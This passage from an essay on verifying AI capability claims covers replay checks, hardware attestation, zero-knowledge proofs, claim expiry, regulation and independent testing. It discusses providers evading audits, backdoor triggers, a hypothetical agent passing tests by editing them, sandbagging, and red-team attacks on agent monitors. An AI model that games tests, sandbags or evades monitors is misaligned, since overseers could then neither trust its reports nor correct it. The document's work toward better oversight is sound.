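By this measure, Kimi's answers to the same prompt were barely more alike than answers from different models, which matched at 0.114 on average. One extra word near the start of an answer can lower the score sharply, because it shifts every character after it. Zhou also tried three other similarity measures and recommends using all four together.

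A single comparison of characters is weak evidence. At Zhou's best threshold, the rates of wrongly rejecting the declared model and wrongly accepting another add up to 43%. Zhou suggests lowering the threshold to 0.10 for prose. The average match between different models is 0.114, not well below 0.10 as Zhou describes it, so many answers from a substitute would probably pass.

### What 100 clean replays show

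Zhou's bounded-divergence theorem turns a series of passed checks into a limit on substitution. If a system passes all $n$ checks, then with confidence $1-\alpha$ it would fail on at most a share

$$\epsilon = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}$$

of requests. This is the same bound as for a test with no successes, with failed comparisons in place of successful attacks. For $n = 100$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, it gives 2.95%. A service that handles a million requests a day could still give 29,500 answers a day that would fail the comparison. The limit also doesn't cover harmful answers that pass. A repair that matches the original except for one line could still introduce a security flaw.

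The theorem assumes that the checks are independent and look like ordinary use. Here is how 100 checks would fare against four invented providers, if every substituted answer failed the comparison and every genuine one passed:

| What the provider does | Chance that all 100 checks pass |
|---|---|
| Substitutes 10% of answers at random | 0.003% |
| Substitutes 1% of answers at random | 37% |
| Substitutes only when a request contains a phrase found in one request in 10,000 | 99% |
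| Substitutes every answer except on requests it recognises as checks | 100% |

The theorem holds for the first three providers. The second and third will often pass, but their substitution rates are below 2.95%. For the fourth, the bound is far too low, because nearly every customer gets the substitute. This case is plausible, since *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* lists both random mixing and evading benchmark questions among a provider's possible countermeasures.

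Zhou proposes a periodic audit with a suite of 50 prompts for each skill, but a provider could learn to recognise a fixed suite. It would be safer to choose the requests to check at random from signed records after the service has answered, because the provider could no longer treat those requests differently. But customers would then have to show the verifier real requests, which may be confidential.

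An honest provider's service also needs to be highly repeatable. If genuine answers fail the comparison 1% of the time, the provider has a 37% chance of passing 100 checks in a row. A verifier could allow some failures, but that would loosen the bound.

Zhou also tested replay on altered models, made by training three kinds of hidden trigger into each of three small open models. Replay detected at least 90% of the altered models in every configuration, because the training had also changed their ordinary answers. Zhou leaves open whether a subtler method could add a trigger without changing the model's ordinary answers.

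When several agents work in sequence, the sequence can't be fully verified if one of the agents is unverifiable. For example, if an agent that can't be replayed writes a bug report for a coding agent, a replay could show that the coding agent processed the report correctly, but not that the report came from the model that was supposed to write it.

The most serious obstacle is obtaining a trusted copy of the model. If the model is closed, the verifier may have to call the same provider again. If that provider always serves the same substitute, the outputs will match and the check will miss the substitution. Song points out that customers of closed models never have the weights, full hidden context and random seed needed for a proper replay.

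An auditor who has the weights can compare the model's internal activity as well as its text. *TOPLOC* records a fingerprint of that activity, using 258 bytes for every 32 new tokens. In its tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision with no false alarms, and checking was much faster than generating the text.

Outsiders have to rely on statistics to check which system is running. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) cites evidence that methods for identifying a model by its outputs miss quantized substitutes. The paper's test is designed to detect quantization, jailbreaks, further training and complete replacement, and the experiments include three major commercial services.

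### Protected hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer, isolated even from the machine's own operating system. Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) explain in *KNOX* how an outsider can check what has been loaded into it. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the loaded code and initial data, then signs a report containing that fingerprint. The outsider checks the signature against the chip manufacturer's certificates and compares the fingerprint with the expected one.

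Signed reports from protected hardware could link a test to a live service. An auditor could run a benchmark in the hardware and get a signed report containing the score and hashes of the weights and test code. If the service later produced a signed report with the same weights hash, a customer would know that the tested weights were in use, without seeing them. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety benchmarks this way so that developers can keep their models secret and auditors can protect sensitive data. It acknowledges that the result still depends on trusting the hardware makers.

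KNOX applies the technique to an agent's actions. For each user request, it creates a signed list of the tool calls and system calls the agent may make. A monitor checks each action against the list before it happens, and a tamper-resistant log records whether the monitor allowed it. The evidence also includes a hash of the weights. In a prototype on Intel processors and NVIDIA H100 chips, attestation added less than 1% to the running time.

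Such a log would help with the coding agent, whose configuration file can require a sandbox even when none is running. Attestation can show that the software meant to enforce the limits loaded, but not that it makes the right decisions. KNOX, for example, uses a language model to judge whether actions comply with privacy law, and that model can be wrong even when attestation has identified it.

Duddu and colleagues exclude attacks by people with physical access to the machine, and noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks too. This gap is significant when a provider attests its own servers, because the provider has physical access to them. Song objects that the method also shifts trust to the chip maker's keys and firmware and ties it to particular processors.

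### Attested capabilities

A signed report about software can also include claims about what the software can do. Huang (2025), in *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, proposes a format for this called an agent capability token. Like ACPM, the proposal is an Internet-Draft, and this version expired in December 2025. It extends a format for signed claims about devices with eight fields:

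- the agent's identifier;
- its capabilities;
- the policies it must follow;
- the version of the capability declaration;
- a fingerprint of the model;
- a "dynamic proof", such as the answer to a challenge;
- separate signed tokens for the agent's components;
- endorsements from a registry or certifying body.

The issuer must sign every claim, and the token should contain dates and single-use numbers to prevent reuse of old tokens. These rules protect the claims from tampering, but the claims can contain very little information. The draft's example of capabilities lists planning methods and the labels "web_access" and "code_exec", with no success rates or operating conditions. The model's fingerprint may be a hash of its weights or merely an identifier. An endorsement may cover the claims themselves or only their format, so a customer could wrongly assume that someone had approved the claims.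 The dynamic proof could supply evidence of ability, but Huang doesn't define what a challenge should test.

*TessIndex* goes further by making the agent perform a "dummy task" in protected hardware. The agent's creator chooses tests from a public library, and independent verifiers check the evidence from the task against those tests. Once the verifiers agree, the system records the proof on a blockchain and marks the agent as "Verified".

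The proof connects a result to the software that produced it, which a self-declared list of skills can't do. But one success in one attempt shows only that the success rate is at least 5%, at 95% confidence, and even that assumes the task was a random draw from the work the agent will do. Many agents call a model hosted elsewhere, and attesting the machine that runs the agent's code would provide no information about that model. The proposal includes no measured costs, and it leaves defences against fake capability claims and reused attestations to future work.

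### Proofs of computation

With cryptographic proofs, the customer doesn't have to trust a chip maker. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short string that fixes them without revealing them. With each answer, the provider sends a proof that the committed weights produce that answer from that request. The customer can check the proof without having the weights. A proof that reveals nothing beyond the truth of what it proves is called a zero-knowledge proof.

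Such proofs used to be very slow for large models. *DiFR* reports that a 2024 system called zkLLM took 986 seconds to generate the commitment for a 13-billion-parameter model, then 803 seconds to prove one pass through it. Some systems are still slow. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) timed one on an ordinary processor with three versions of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Proofs for just 16 tokens took between 104 and 526 seconds.

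Two systems from 2026 are much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves the computation of Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds with one graphics processor. The paper also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters.

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on one graphics processor | About 44 tokens per second | About 111 tokens per second |
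| Proving time | 41 to 50 times the computation | 71 to 93 times the time an eight-processor server takes to read the prompt |
| Proof size | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens | About 18.8 MB per request |
| Does it hide the weights? | No; about 19,000 proofs would reveal them | Yes |
| What a proof covers | The whole reply | One token by default |

In the proving-time row, Sable's figure comes from Solberg and FlashProve's from Song. Sable's proof costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. The proof can leak the model's weights, so it suits open models better than secret ones.

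Sable and FlashProve both prove the computation of an altered model, which uses exact integer arithmetic in place of the usual floating-point arithmetic. In floating-point arithmetic, rounding can change with the order of operations, so the same model can give slightly different results on different machines. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chooses the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. For two Qwen3 models, the integer versions scored at most 1.7 percentage points lower than the originals on the benchmarks MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (mathematics).

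That difference is small, but an envelope has to describe the version that customers use. A provider that wants to prove its answers must serve the integer model and repeat the capability tests on it. Otherwise, the proofs and the envelope would be about different models.

Song's own system, FlashProve-Next, leaves the running model unchanged and proves only random samples of its computation. If a share $\sigma$ of the computation is wrong, $k$ samples all miss the problem with probability

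$$(1-\sigma)^k.$$

By default, the system is designed to catch a provider only if at least half the computation is wrong. A provider could therefore skip just under half and pass every time. Lowering the threshold to a tenth would increase the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiply the work needed for a proof by about 6.6. In one measurement, a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of processor time.

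*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) also gives up some certainty for speed, by revealing the values along a path through the network instead of proving the whole computation. Committing to those values takes 5.8 milliseconds, and verification takes 12.44 milliseconds. zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to prove an inference for Llama-2-7B and 2.36 seconds to verify it.

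To prove a test score, a developer would have to prove every answer in the test and then the grading. If the coding agent used a million tokens on each of its 300 issues, proving the model's part at Sable's speed and price would take one graphics processor about 78 days and cost roughly $4,700. That is affordable for an important test, and using many processors at once would shorten the wait.

A zero-knowledge proof of the model's computation would still leave out the most important part of this test, the test runner's evidence that the coding agent's repair works. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing zero-knowledge systems for language models prove only the model's computation for a single inference. A dishonest provider could invent the results of tool calls and so steer what the agent does next. The test runner is one of those tools, so the developer would have to prove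 or attest its work separately.

### A genuine record of a bad test

If the binding is perfect, the coding agent attempts its 300 issues in sound protected hardware, the signed report records 171 successes, and the live service then attests that it is running the same weights, scaffold and tools. A customer can therefore be confident that the system they are using is the one that was tested.

Suppose the agent passed 30 of the issues by editing the tests instead of fixing the bugs. Its real score is then 141 of 300, or 47%, which is below the claimed 50%. Every hash, signature and proof is still valid, because the software did run and the test runner did report 171 passes. Attested hardware would likewise have certified the BBH score of 25.14 that came from a model not stopping its output when it should have.

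The problem is worse for the upper-bound claim, because attestation doesn't support its assumptions about elicitation and sandbagging. An attested record of 300 failed attacks also can't show whether the developer ran the test 20 times and kept only the most favorable record. Publishing a hash of the test plan in advance would make this selective reporting harder, if the developer couldn't secretly register several plans.

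A customer can use these methods to establish who made a claim, which software it concerns and which computation produced the evidence. Someone still has to examine the tasks, the grading and the elicitation effort to find out whether the test measured the ability named in the claim.

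## When the statement stops being true

Even if every claim in the coding agent's file is true when its developer signs it, some may be false three months later without anyone having edited the file. Six kinds of change can cause this.

| What changes | Which claims can fail | Can software detect the change? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights, through a new model or further training | Ability claims in both directions | Yes, if the operator can hash or attest the weights |
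| The scaffold or tools | Ability claims in both directions, and access claims | Yes, from the hash of the scaffold or tool list |
| Computing per attempt | Mainly upper bounds | Yes for the operator's own limits, but not for a copy that someone else runs |
| What the system has learnt in use | Ability claims in both directions | Software can detect new weights or notes, but not whether they matter |
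| The other systems it works with | Upper bounds, and limits on what the whole group can reach | Only if one operator controls them all |
| The best known way to elicit ability | Upper bounds | No, because nothing in the system changes |

Counterintuitively, an upgrade can break a lower bound, because newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. Removing tools can also break an upper bound. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to two raised its success rate from 80% to 100%.

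Most language models keep the same weights after release, but an agent that saves notes between sessions changes with every task. If the file's hash covers the notes, each change to them invalidates the file, but if the hash leaves them out, nothing flags the change. The operator could clear the notes at fixed intervals, or test the agent with a typical set of notes in place.

Every hash still matches after an outsider publishes a better prompting method. If the method gets the system past an upper bound that covers all prompts, that bound was already false when the developer signed it. The coding agent's bound stays true because it covers only two named scaffolds, but the assumption that attackers are no better at elicitation than the developer's team may no longer hold.

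### Gains from outside the model

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call such improvements "non-model gains", because they don't depend on advances in the underlying model. The researchers work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI. They argue that developers and regulators mostly assess models before release, and that this works less well as more of the progress comes afterwards. They divide the gains into three categories:

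- Inference gain comes from more computing while the model works. One such technique brought a small model, Qwen3-4B, level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times more tokens.
- Systems gain comes from scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning for a narrow use. With a code browser and a debugger, Google's Big Sleep became the first language-model agent to find a previously unknown software flaw.
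- Asset gain comes from resources that the developer and testers don't have, such as classified data or military hardware. Its size is hard to estimate because so few people can test it. Goemans and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that specialised data can help as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute.

They expect three more sources to matter later: robot bodies, learning after release, and the combined effects of many interacting AI systems. The evidence is other people's results, mostly striking successes, so it shows that large gains happen but not how often. The categories also don't match what software can detect. For example, fine-tuning counts as a systems gain, but a hash reveals it only if someone fine-tunes the operator's own copy.

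Goemans and colleagues think the absolute ceiling of a model's capabilities is increasingly hard to determine. They recommend that developers ask what someone with given resources could get out of the model in a given time, then reassess released models as new techniques appear. Developers could find these techniques by watching agent leaderboards, GitHub, research papers and social media. They could also forecast gains they haven't yet seen. This looks most feasible for inference gains, which follow fairly regular curves.

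The coding agent's entry already records such resources (four experts and 240 hours). It should also record when they did the work, because the same four people might achieve much more a year later with tools others have published since.

The paper also sets out the opposing view. Big Sleep and other well-known agents ran on models at or near the frontier, so the underlying model may still be the main constraint, and controlling it may still be the best way to control risk. Goemans and colleagues agree that models still need to be assessed, but reply that gains from outside the model raise what weaker, widely available models can do, which increases the number of people who could cause harm. They also concede that some of their proposed alternatives, such as monitoring by cloud companies, face legal and technical barriers that may be insurmountable.

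The objection matters less for an envelope than for AI policy as a whole, because an envelope's upper bound applies to one system. The bound stops being true once a gain takes that system past the threshold, even if a better model would have gained more.

### How much a fixed model can gain

The ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games provide a clear case of a discovery by outsiders. *PRO-LONG* (2026) introduced a way for an agent to keep its whole game history in a file and search it with code. The makers of Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for agents, built the method into their own harness and ran it with Anthropic's Opus 5. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* compares their score with the 30.16% previously listed for the same model.

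The comparison isn't exact, because the toolkit's makers used 25 games and the listed score may come from a different set. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest how much the set matters. With the official harness, the model scored 7.8% on the benchmark and 13.3% on the public games, a difference that would explain only a small part of a 70-point gap. Anyone who had certified that Opus 5 scores "at most 35%" with any harness would have been badly wrong, and no check on the model would have revealed the error.

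PRO-LONG also matched or beat the best earlier results with 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer tokens. A bound with a token limit can therefore become false as methods become more efficient. If the limit is in dollars, falling prices can have the same effect.

The effect of larger budgets varies greatly by task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far more tokens than usual, summarised long histories and let the models submit repeatedly:

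| Benchmark | Typical token limit | Raised limit | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

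The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. Gains on software tasks were small partly because the limits were already generous, since AISI found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on such tasks by about 25%. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

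Attacks on software fit that description. AISI measures the length of a cybersecurity task by the time a person would need, and estimates the longest task a model can complete with 80% reliability. For one recent model, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 40 minutes to about four hours. But *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports a negligible gain from a larger budget for one model on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges.

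Researchers disagree about how much scaffolds matter. Zhang and colleagues tested three models with three scaffolds on 100 software tasks. Changing the scaffold moved each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved it by at most 5. But *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimates that the choice of model has 5.2 times the effect of the choice of scaffold. Zhang and colleagues chose models of similar strength, which would make the choice of model seem less important. The ratio between the two effects hardly matters here, because an envelope describes one named model. Even the smaller estimate of the scaffold's effect, a range of 8.7 points, could lower the coding agent from 57% to below its claimed 50%.

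A new scaffold can also break a claim even when the success rate barely changes. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran Qwen 3.6 Plus on 50 tasks with different scaffolds. It solved 48% with Goose and 50% with OpenCode, but used about 28,000 tokens per solved task with Goose and 1.15 million with OpenCode. Part of the gap may come from how each scaffold counts tokens. Still, a claim that sets a limit of 100,000 tokens per task might hold with Goose but fail with OpenCode.

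### What an expiry rule contains

A single end date can't handle all these changes. The coding agent's file needs a rule more like this:

```yaml
validity:
  expires: 2027-03-31
  retest_after:
    new_weights: [lower_bounds, upper_bounds]
    new_scaffold_or_tools: [access, lower_bounds, upper_bounds]
    higher_budget: [upper_bounds]
    new_connected_system: [access, upper_bounds]
    new_public_method: [upper_bounds]
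    serious_incident: [claims_involved]
  until_retested: suspended
  watch:
    sources: [leaderboards, code repositories, security forums]
    every_days: 7
    owner: security team
  notify: all current and past recipients
```

New weights don't require a new access proof, because the proof holds for any model. But a stronger model is more likely to find a bug in the runtime, so a cautious operator would still repeat the security tests.

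The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, has similar triggers for updating a model's safety report. They include further training, new tools, more computing power, serious incidents and developments that undermine earlier tests. A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish updating the report before releasing the change. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

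The end date is a backstop for changes that nobody notices. Suppose that discoveries capable of breaking an upper bound arrive at random, $\lambda$ times a year on average. The chance that at least one has arrived after $t$ years is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda t}.$$

If discoveries that make a claim false happen once a year on average, the chance that the claim has become false is 8% after one month, 22% after three months and 39% after six. Nobody knows the true rate, but it is probably higher for hacking than for medical questions, so claims in the same file may need different expiry dates.

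Software should also distinguish between claims that are suspended pending a retest, expired because their end date has passed, and withdrawn because the signer now believes they are false or unsupported. Only withdrawal gives customers reason to re-examine past decisions, so a withdrawal notice should identify the claim and the date from which it was unreliable. If a tool change made the claim unreliable, that is the date of the change. If testers found a better way to elicit a capability, the claim may have been unreliable since the day the developer signed the file, so former customers need the notice too.

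### Giving the coding agent web search

Suppose the company adds a web-search tool in January. The tool list no longer matches its hash, so software suspends the file. The line "network: none" is now false. The developer could replace it with "network: search service only", but a search query can carry source code out of the company. Access to private code and permission to send queries may therefore be a forbidden combination.

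The upper bound needs the most work. Working attacks for published flaws are often online, so an agent that failed 300 times without search might now find one and copy it. The experts have to look for the best set-up again before repeating the 300 attempts, because they chose the old one for an agent that couldn't search.

Even a good result would soon be out of date. A flaw with no public attack in January may have one in February, without any change to the agent or the tool's hash. The company could avoid this by limiting the search to a saved copy of programming documentation with its own hash. The agent would lose access to recent pages, but the result would stay valid as long as the copy stayed the same.

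Search may help the agent fix bugs, or it may distract the agent. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that a new scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves without improving its overall score. Rerunning only the 129 issues that the agent failed before is therefore not enough. Suppose that with search it fixes 20 of those but now fails 40 of the 171 it used to fix. The partial rerun would give 191 fixes out of 300, but the real figure is 151, which is too few to support "at least 50%".

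### What retesting costs

With invented but plausible prices, a full retest might cost this much:

| Part of the retest | Cost |
|---|---|
| 300 issues at $5 each | $1,500 |
| 300 four-hour attacks at $40 each | $12,000 |
| 240 hours of expert elicitation at $150 an hour | $36,000 |
| Total | $49,500 |

Real tests can cost more. ARC Prize lists 12 runs of GPT-6 Astra on one benchmark, with two harnesses and six levels of reasoning effort, and together they cost about $358,500.

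Updates are frequent. McFadyen and colleagues list 12 models that OpenAI and Anthropic released between April 2025 and April 2026, about one a month. According to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), scaffolds change much faster than models. If the company updated its scaffold every week, full retests would cost about $2.6 million a year. Retesting only the lower bound would cost $78,000, and automated access checks would cost very little.

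The company could cut the bill to about $198,000 by freezing its software and releasing updates once a quarter. It could also make a weaker claim after a minor update. Fifty-nine attacks without a success would cost $2,360 and support a bound of 5% instead of 1%, provided the old set-up was still the strongest.

A better option for upper bounds is to give the agent ample tools and computing in the original test. If the experts had given it web search and a large token budget, the bound would already have covered the new tool. The agent might have done better with this help, so the company might have had to accept a higher bound. The EU code also asks developers to leave a safety margin for improvements after the assessment. AISI's results suggest that a margin based on last year's model would be too small, because newer models gain more from extra computing.

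No margin reliably covers a method nobody has invented yet, so someone still has to follow the leaderboards and security forums every week, even if the company never updates its software.

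## Who requires, checks and answers for the statement

No law requires a developer to publish a capability envelope. The European Union, California and New York require the largest AI developers to disclose some of the information one would contain, but mostly in prose. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the existing rules and voluntary commitments share no definitions, thresholds or reporting formats. A program written to read one kind of report therefore couldn't read another.

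### What the rules require

| Rule | Status | What a developer reports about capability |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signing is voluntary, but the duties behind it have applied since August 2, 2025 | Capabilities, propensities and affordances of the most capable models, with test results |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and a summary of risk assessments for each new model |
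| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Much the same as in California |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary | Whatever the government asks for when a developer submits a model for review |
| NIST guidance | Voluntary | Nothing, but it advises on how to test and report |

The EU's code comes closest to an envelope. Every developer that signs it keeps a Model Documentation Form, which records details such as the model's name, architecture, size and intended uses. The developer also provides evidence of authenticity, such as a hash of the model's files or the web address of a hosted service. Only the hash ties the form to one set of weights, and the form has no field for a success rate.

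Developers of the most capable models must also send the EU's AI Office a Model Report. An appendix to the code lists the capabilities, propensities and affordances they should consider. The capabilities include offensive cyber skills, long-term planning and tool use, and the propensities include a tendency to make things up and resistance to changes in the model's goals. Affordances are circumstances that affect what a model can bring about, such as its access to tools and data or the amount of human oversight. These categories nearly match the division between ability, propensity and access claims. But the entries are only headings, such as "Offensive cyber capabilities", with no task, budget or threshold, and each developer defines its own tiers of risk.

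The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. Five would be too few to check the score of the coding agent in the earlier example, which passed 30 of its 300 issues by editing the tests. A random sample of five runs would miss all 30 about 59% of the time, while a sample of 30 would miss them less than 5% of the time. The developer must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its case for acceptable risk would no longer hold, and it could write these as the retest triggers in an expiry rule.

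California's law applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish the thresholds they use to decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities. With each new model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. Developers choose the thresholds themselves, and the law doesn't require them to state a confidence level or describe how they elicited the model's capabilities.

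The federal government has formally asked for less. Khan describes the executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, as focused on voluntary clearance before release. But the government may be doing more in practice. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), reports that the administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". If the criteria are unspecified, developers cannot write checkable claims to meet them.

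In January 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide to automated benchmark tests of language models. In February its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched an initiative on standards for AI agents, including their security and identity. The guide is relevant to ability claims and the initiative mainly to access claims, but neither requires anyone to publish results.

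### Developers test themselves

Under all these rules, the developer runs most of the tests and writes up the results. Outside reviewers have found weaknesses in the write-ups. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the report's employee survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the small sample and how the company framed the questions. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

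A statement can also be true but omit how confident the developer is in it. In its public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said it was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public claim has a direction and a threshold but no confidence level. If Anthropic had been required to add one, it would probably have had to drop the claim or raise the threshold.

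An outside check is the obvious remedy, but a light one doesn't achieve much. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's internal report. Reviewers who see only such a report can find bad inferences in it, but they can't tell whether the tests were run badly.

### What outside testers need

How much access a tester needs depends on the claim. For the coding agent, the requirements would look roughly like this:

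| Claim | What an outside tester needs |
|---|---|
| Fixes at least 50% of issues | The agent as customers use it, fresh issues and a budget for tokens |
| Attacks succeed at most 1% of the time | Permission to retrain the model, a version that doesn't refuse, security experts and much more computing |
| Reaches only the listed resources | The runtime's code, its settings and complete logs |
| The file describes the running system | The weights, or attestation from hardware the tester trusts |

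Only the first row is possible with an ordinary customer account. Under the EU's code, developers of the most capable models must use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer can't find qualified people. The code suggests that 20 working days is enough for most evaluations. It also calls for evaluators to have appropriate access, but doesn't define what that means in practice.

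METR has asked for much more. The Decoder reports that METR wants outsiders who investigate misbehaving AI agents to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. Such an investigation could take weeks or months. In its October 2026 proposal, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR asks developers for evidence on three matters: what their internal incidents reveal and whether training may be hiding worse misalignment, whether internal agents could get away with serious harm, and how much automation is speeding up the growth of capabilities. Outsiders can't study any of these through a public interface.

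Some companies have agreed to part of this. In a pilot from February to March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic went further in October and gave a METR team "employee-like access", according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that they have company equipment and desks.

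Deep access has exposed faults. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found new vulnerabilities. A similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in March also found several. These results matter for access claims because an auditor who relies on an agent's logs needs to know that the agent can't evade the monitor that writes them.

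The main objection to giving testers a copy of the weights is security, because each tester who holds a copy is another target for thieves. METR had two security incidents in early 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key for using public models. In the second, attackers, possibly the same ones, probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses. Testers who work on the developer's own machines avoid this risk, but they depend on the developer for almost everything.

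### Testers who depend on the tested

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies supply it with access and tokens, and it raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) nonetheless argues that it is not, because it has too few staff, close social ties to the people it assesses, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR itself has disclosed the social ties and that it works in a research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies.

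The terms of access have improved. Anthropic could veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues or redact any part of it, although it made no redactions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that under the October terms, the company can't veto METR's conclusions. It can still redact. METR's first report under the new terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to disclose this and to share its highest-level conclusions, so readers learned what METR thinks and roughly how much of the basis was withheld. This is better than no disclosure, but it isn't enough for readers to recheck anything.

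To reduce developers' control over their testers, ARI proposes that developers pay examination fees into a fund run by the regulator, which would pay the testers. ARI would also limit the share of a tester's revenue that comes from any one developer, rotate the teams, restrict job moves between testers and developers, and eventually have the government assign one of the two testers for each area of risk. If the two testers disagreed markedly, the regulator would investigate.

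This is the best of the published remedies, but the market is tiny, with roughly five frontier laboratories by Khan's count. A tester that worked only for those five couldn't meet a revenue cap below 20%, and at exactly 20% it would need equal revenue from each. ARI says the cap should reflect the size of the market, and concedes that no healthy market of independent testers exists. Khan suggests that with so few developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. The government would first have to acquire model access, current methods and skilled staff, which Khan says it lacks.

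### Publishing what is dangerous

A truthful envelope could help people misuse an AI system. A criminal could choose which agent to rent by reading that it "turns published flaws into working attacks at least 40% of the time", and a full elicitation log would also give them the prompts and scaffold.

The usual approach is to write two versions, a public one that leaves some material out and a complete one for a regulator. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security. They must keep the unredacted version for five years and, where they safely can, describe what kind of material they removed and why. ARI would keep developers' filings on automated research confidential, with public summaries only for safety, evaluation and oversight.

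Khan objects that OpenAI's June 2026 plan for federal legislation would have the developer both write the report and decide what to withhold, under categories "broad enough to absorb almost anything". Khan proposes a defined schema of fields, a confidential unredacted copy for the regulator, and someone to rule on disputed redactions. Anthropic's explanation of its redactions to the METR report shows why such rulings are needed. The company said it aimed to remove information that could accelerate other AI developers. That may be a legitimate reason, but it protects the developer from competitors, and a developer could use it to withhold nearly any result about a strong model.

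Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that published evidence lets companies learn from one another's safety work, brings in scientists with different incentives, and lets the public judge the evaluators. If a tester gives only a verdict, outsiders can't tell whether the tester was careless or too friendly. Cotra accepts some limits on openness, and METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in included its methodology but not its prompts or code.

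A structured file makes the compromise easier, because the developer can redact field by field. For the coding agent's dangerous task, it could publish the threshold, the budget, the number of runs and the hours of elicitation, and give the regulator the log. It could also publish a hash of the log, so that any later change to the withheld part could be detected. The published threshold would still reveal something to attackers, so for the most dangerous tasks the regulator may have to publish only that the claim passed.

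### Training to the test

If customers or regulators rely on a score, developers have a reason to train for it. For useful abilities, this raises the score on the listed tasks more than on similar ones. For dangerous abilities, developers have a reason to want a low score, because it can spare them expensive safeguards. They could train the model to fail or refuse on that kind of test, or make little effort to elicit the ability. Cotra sees the same difficulty with alignment tests, where it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to game them.

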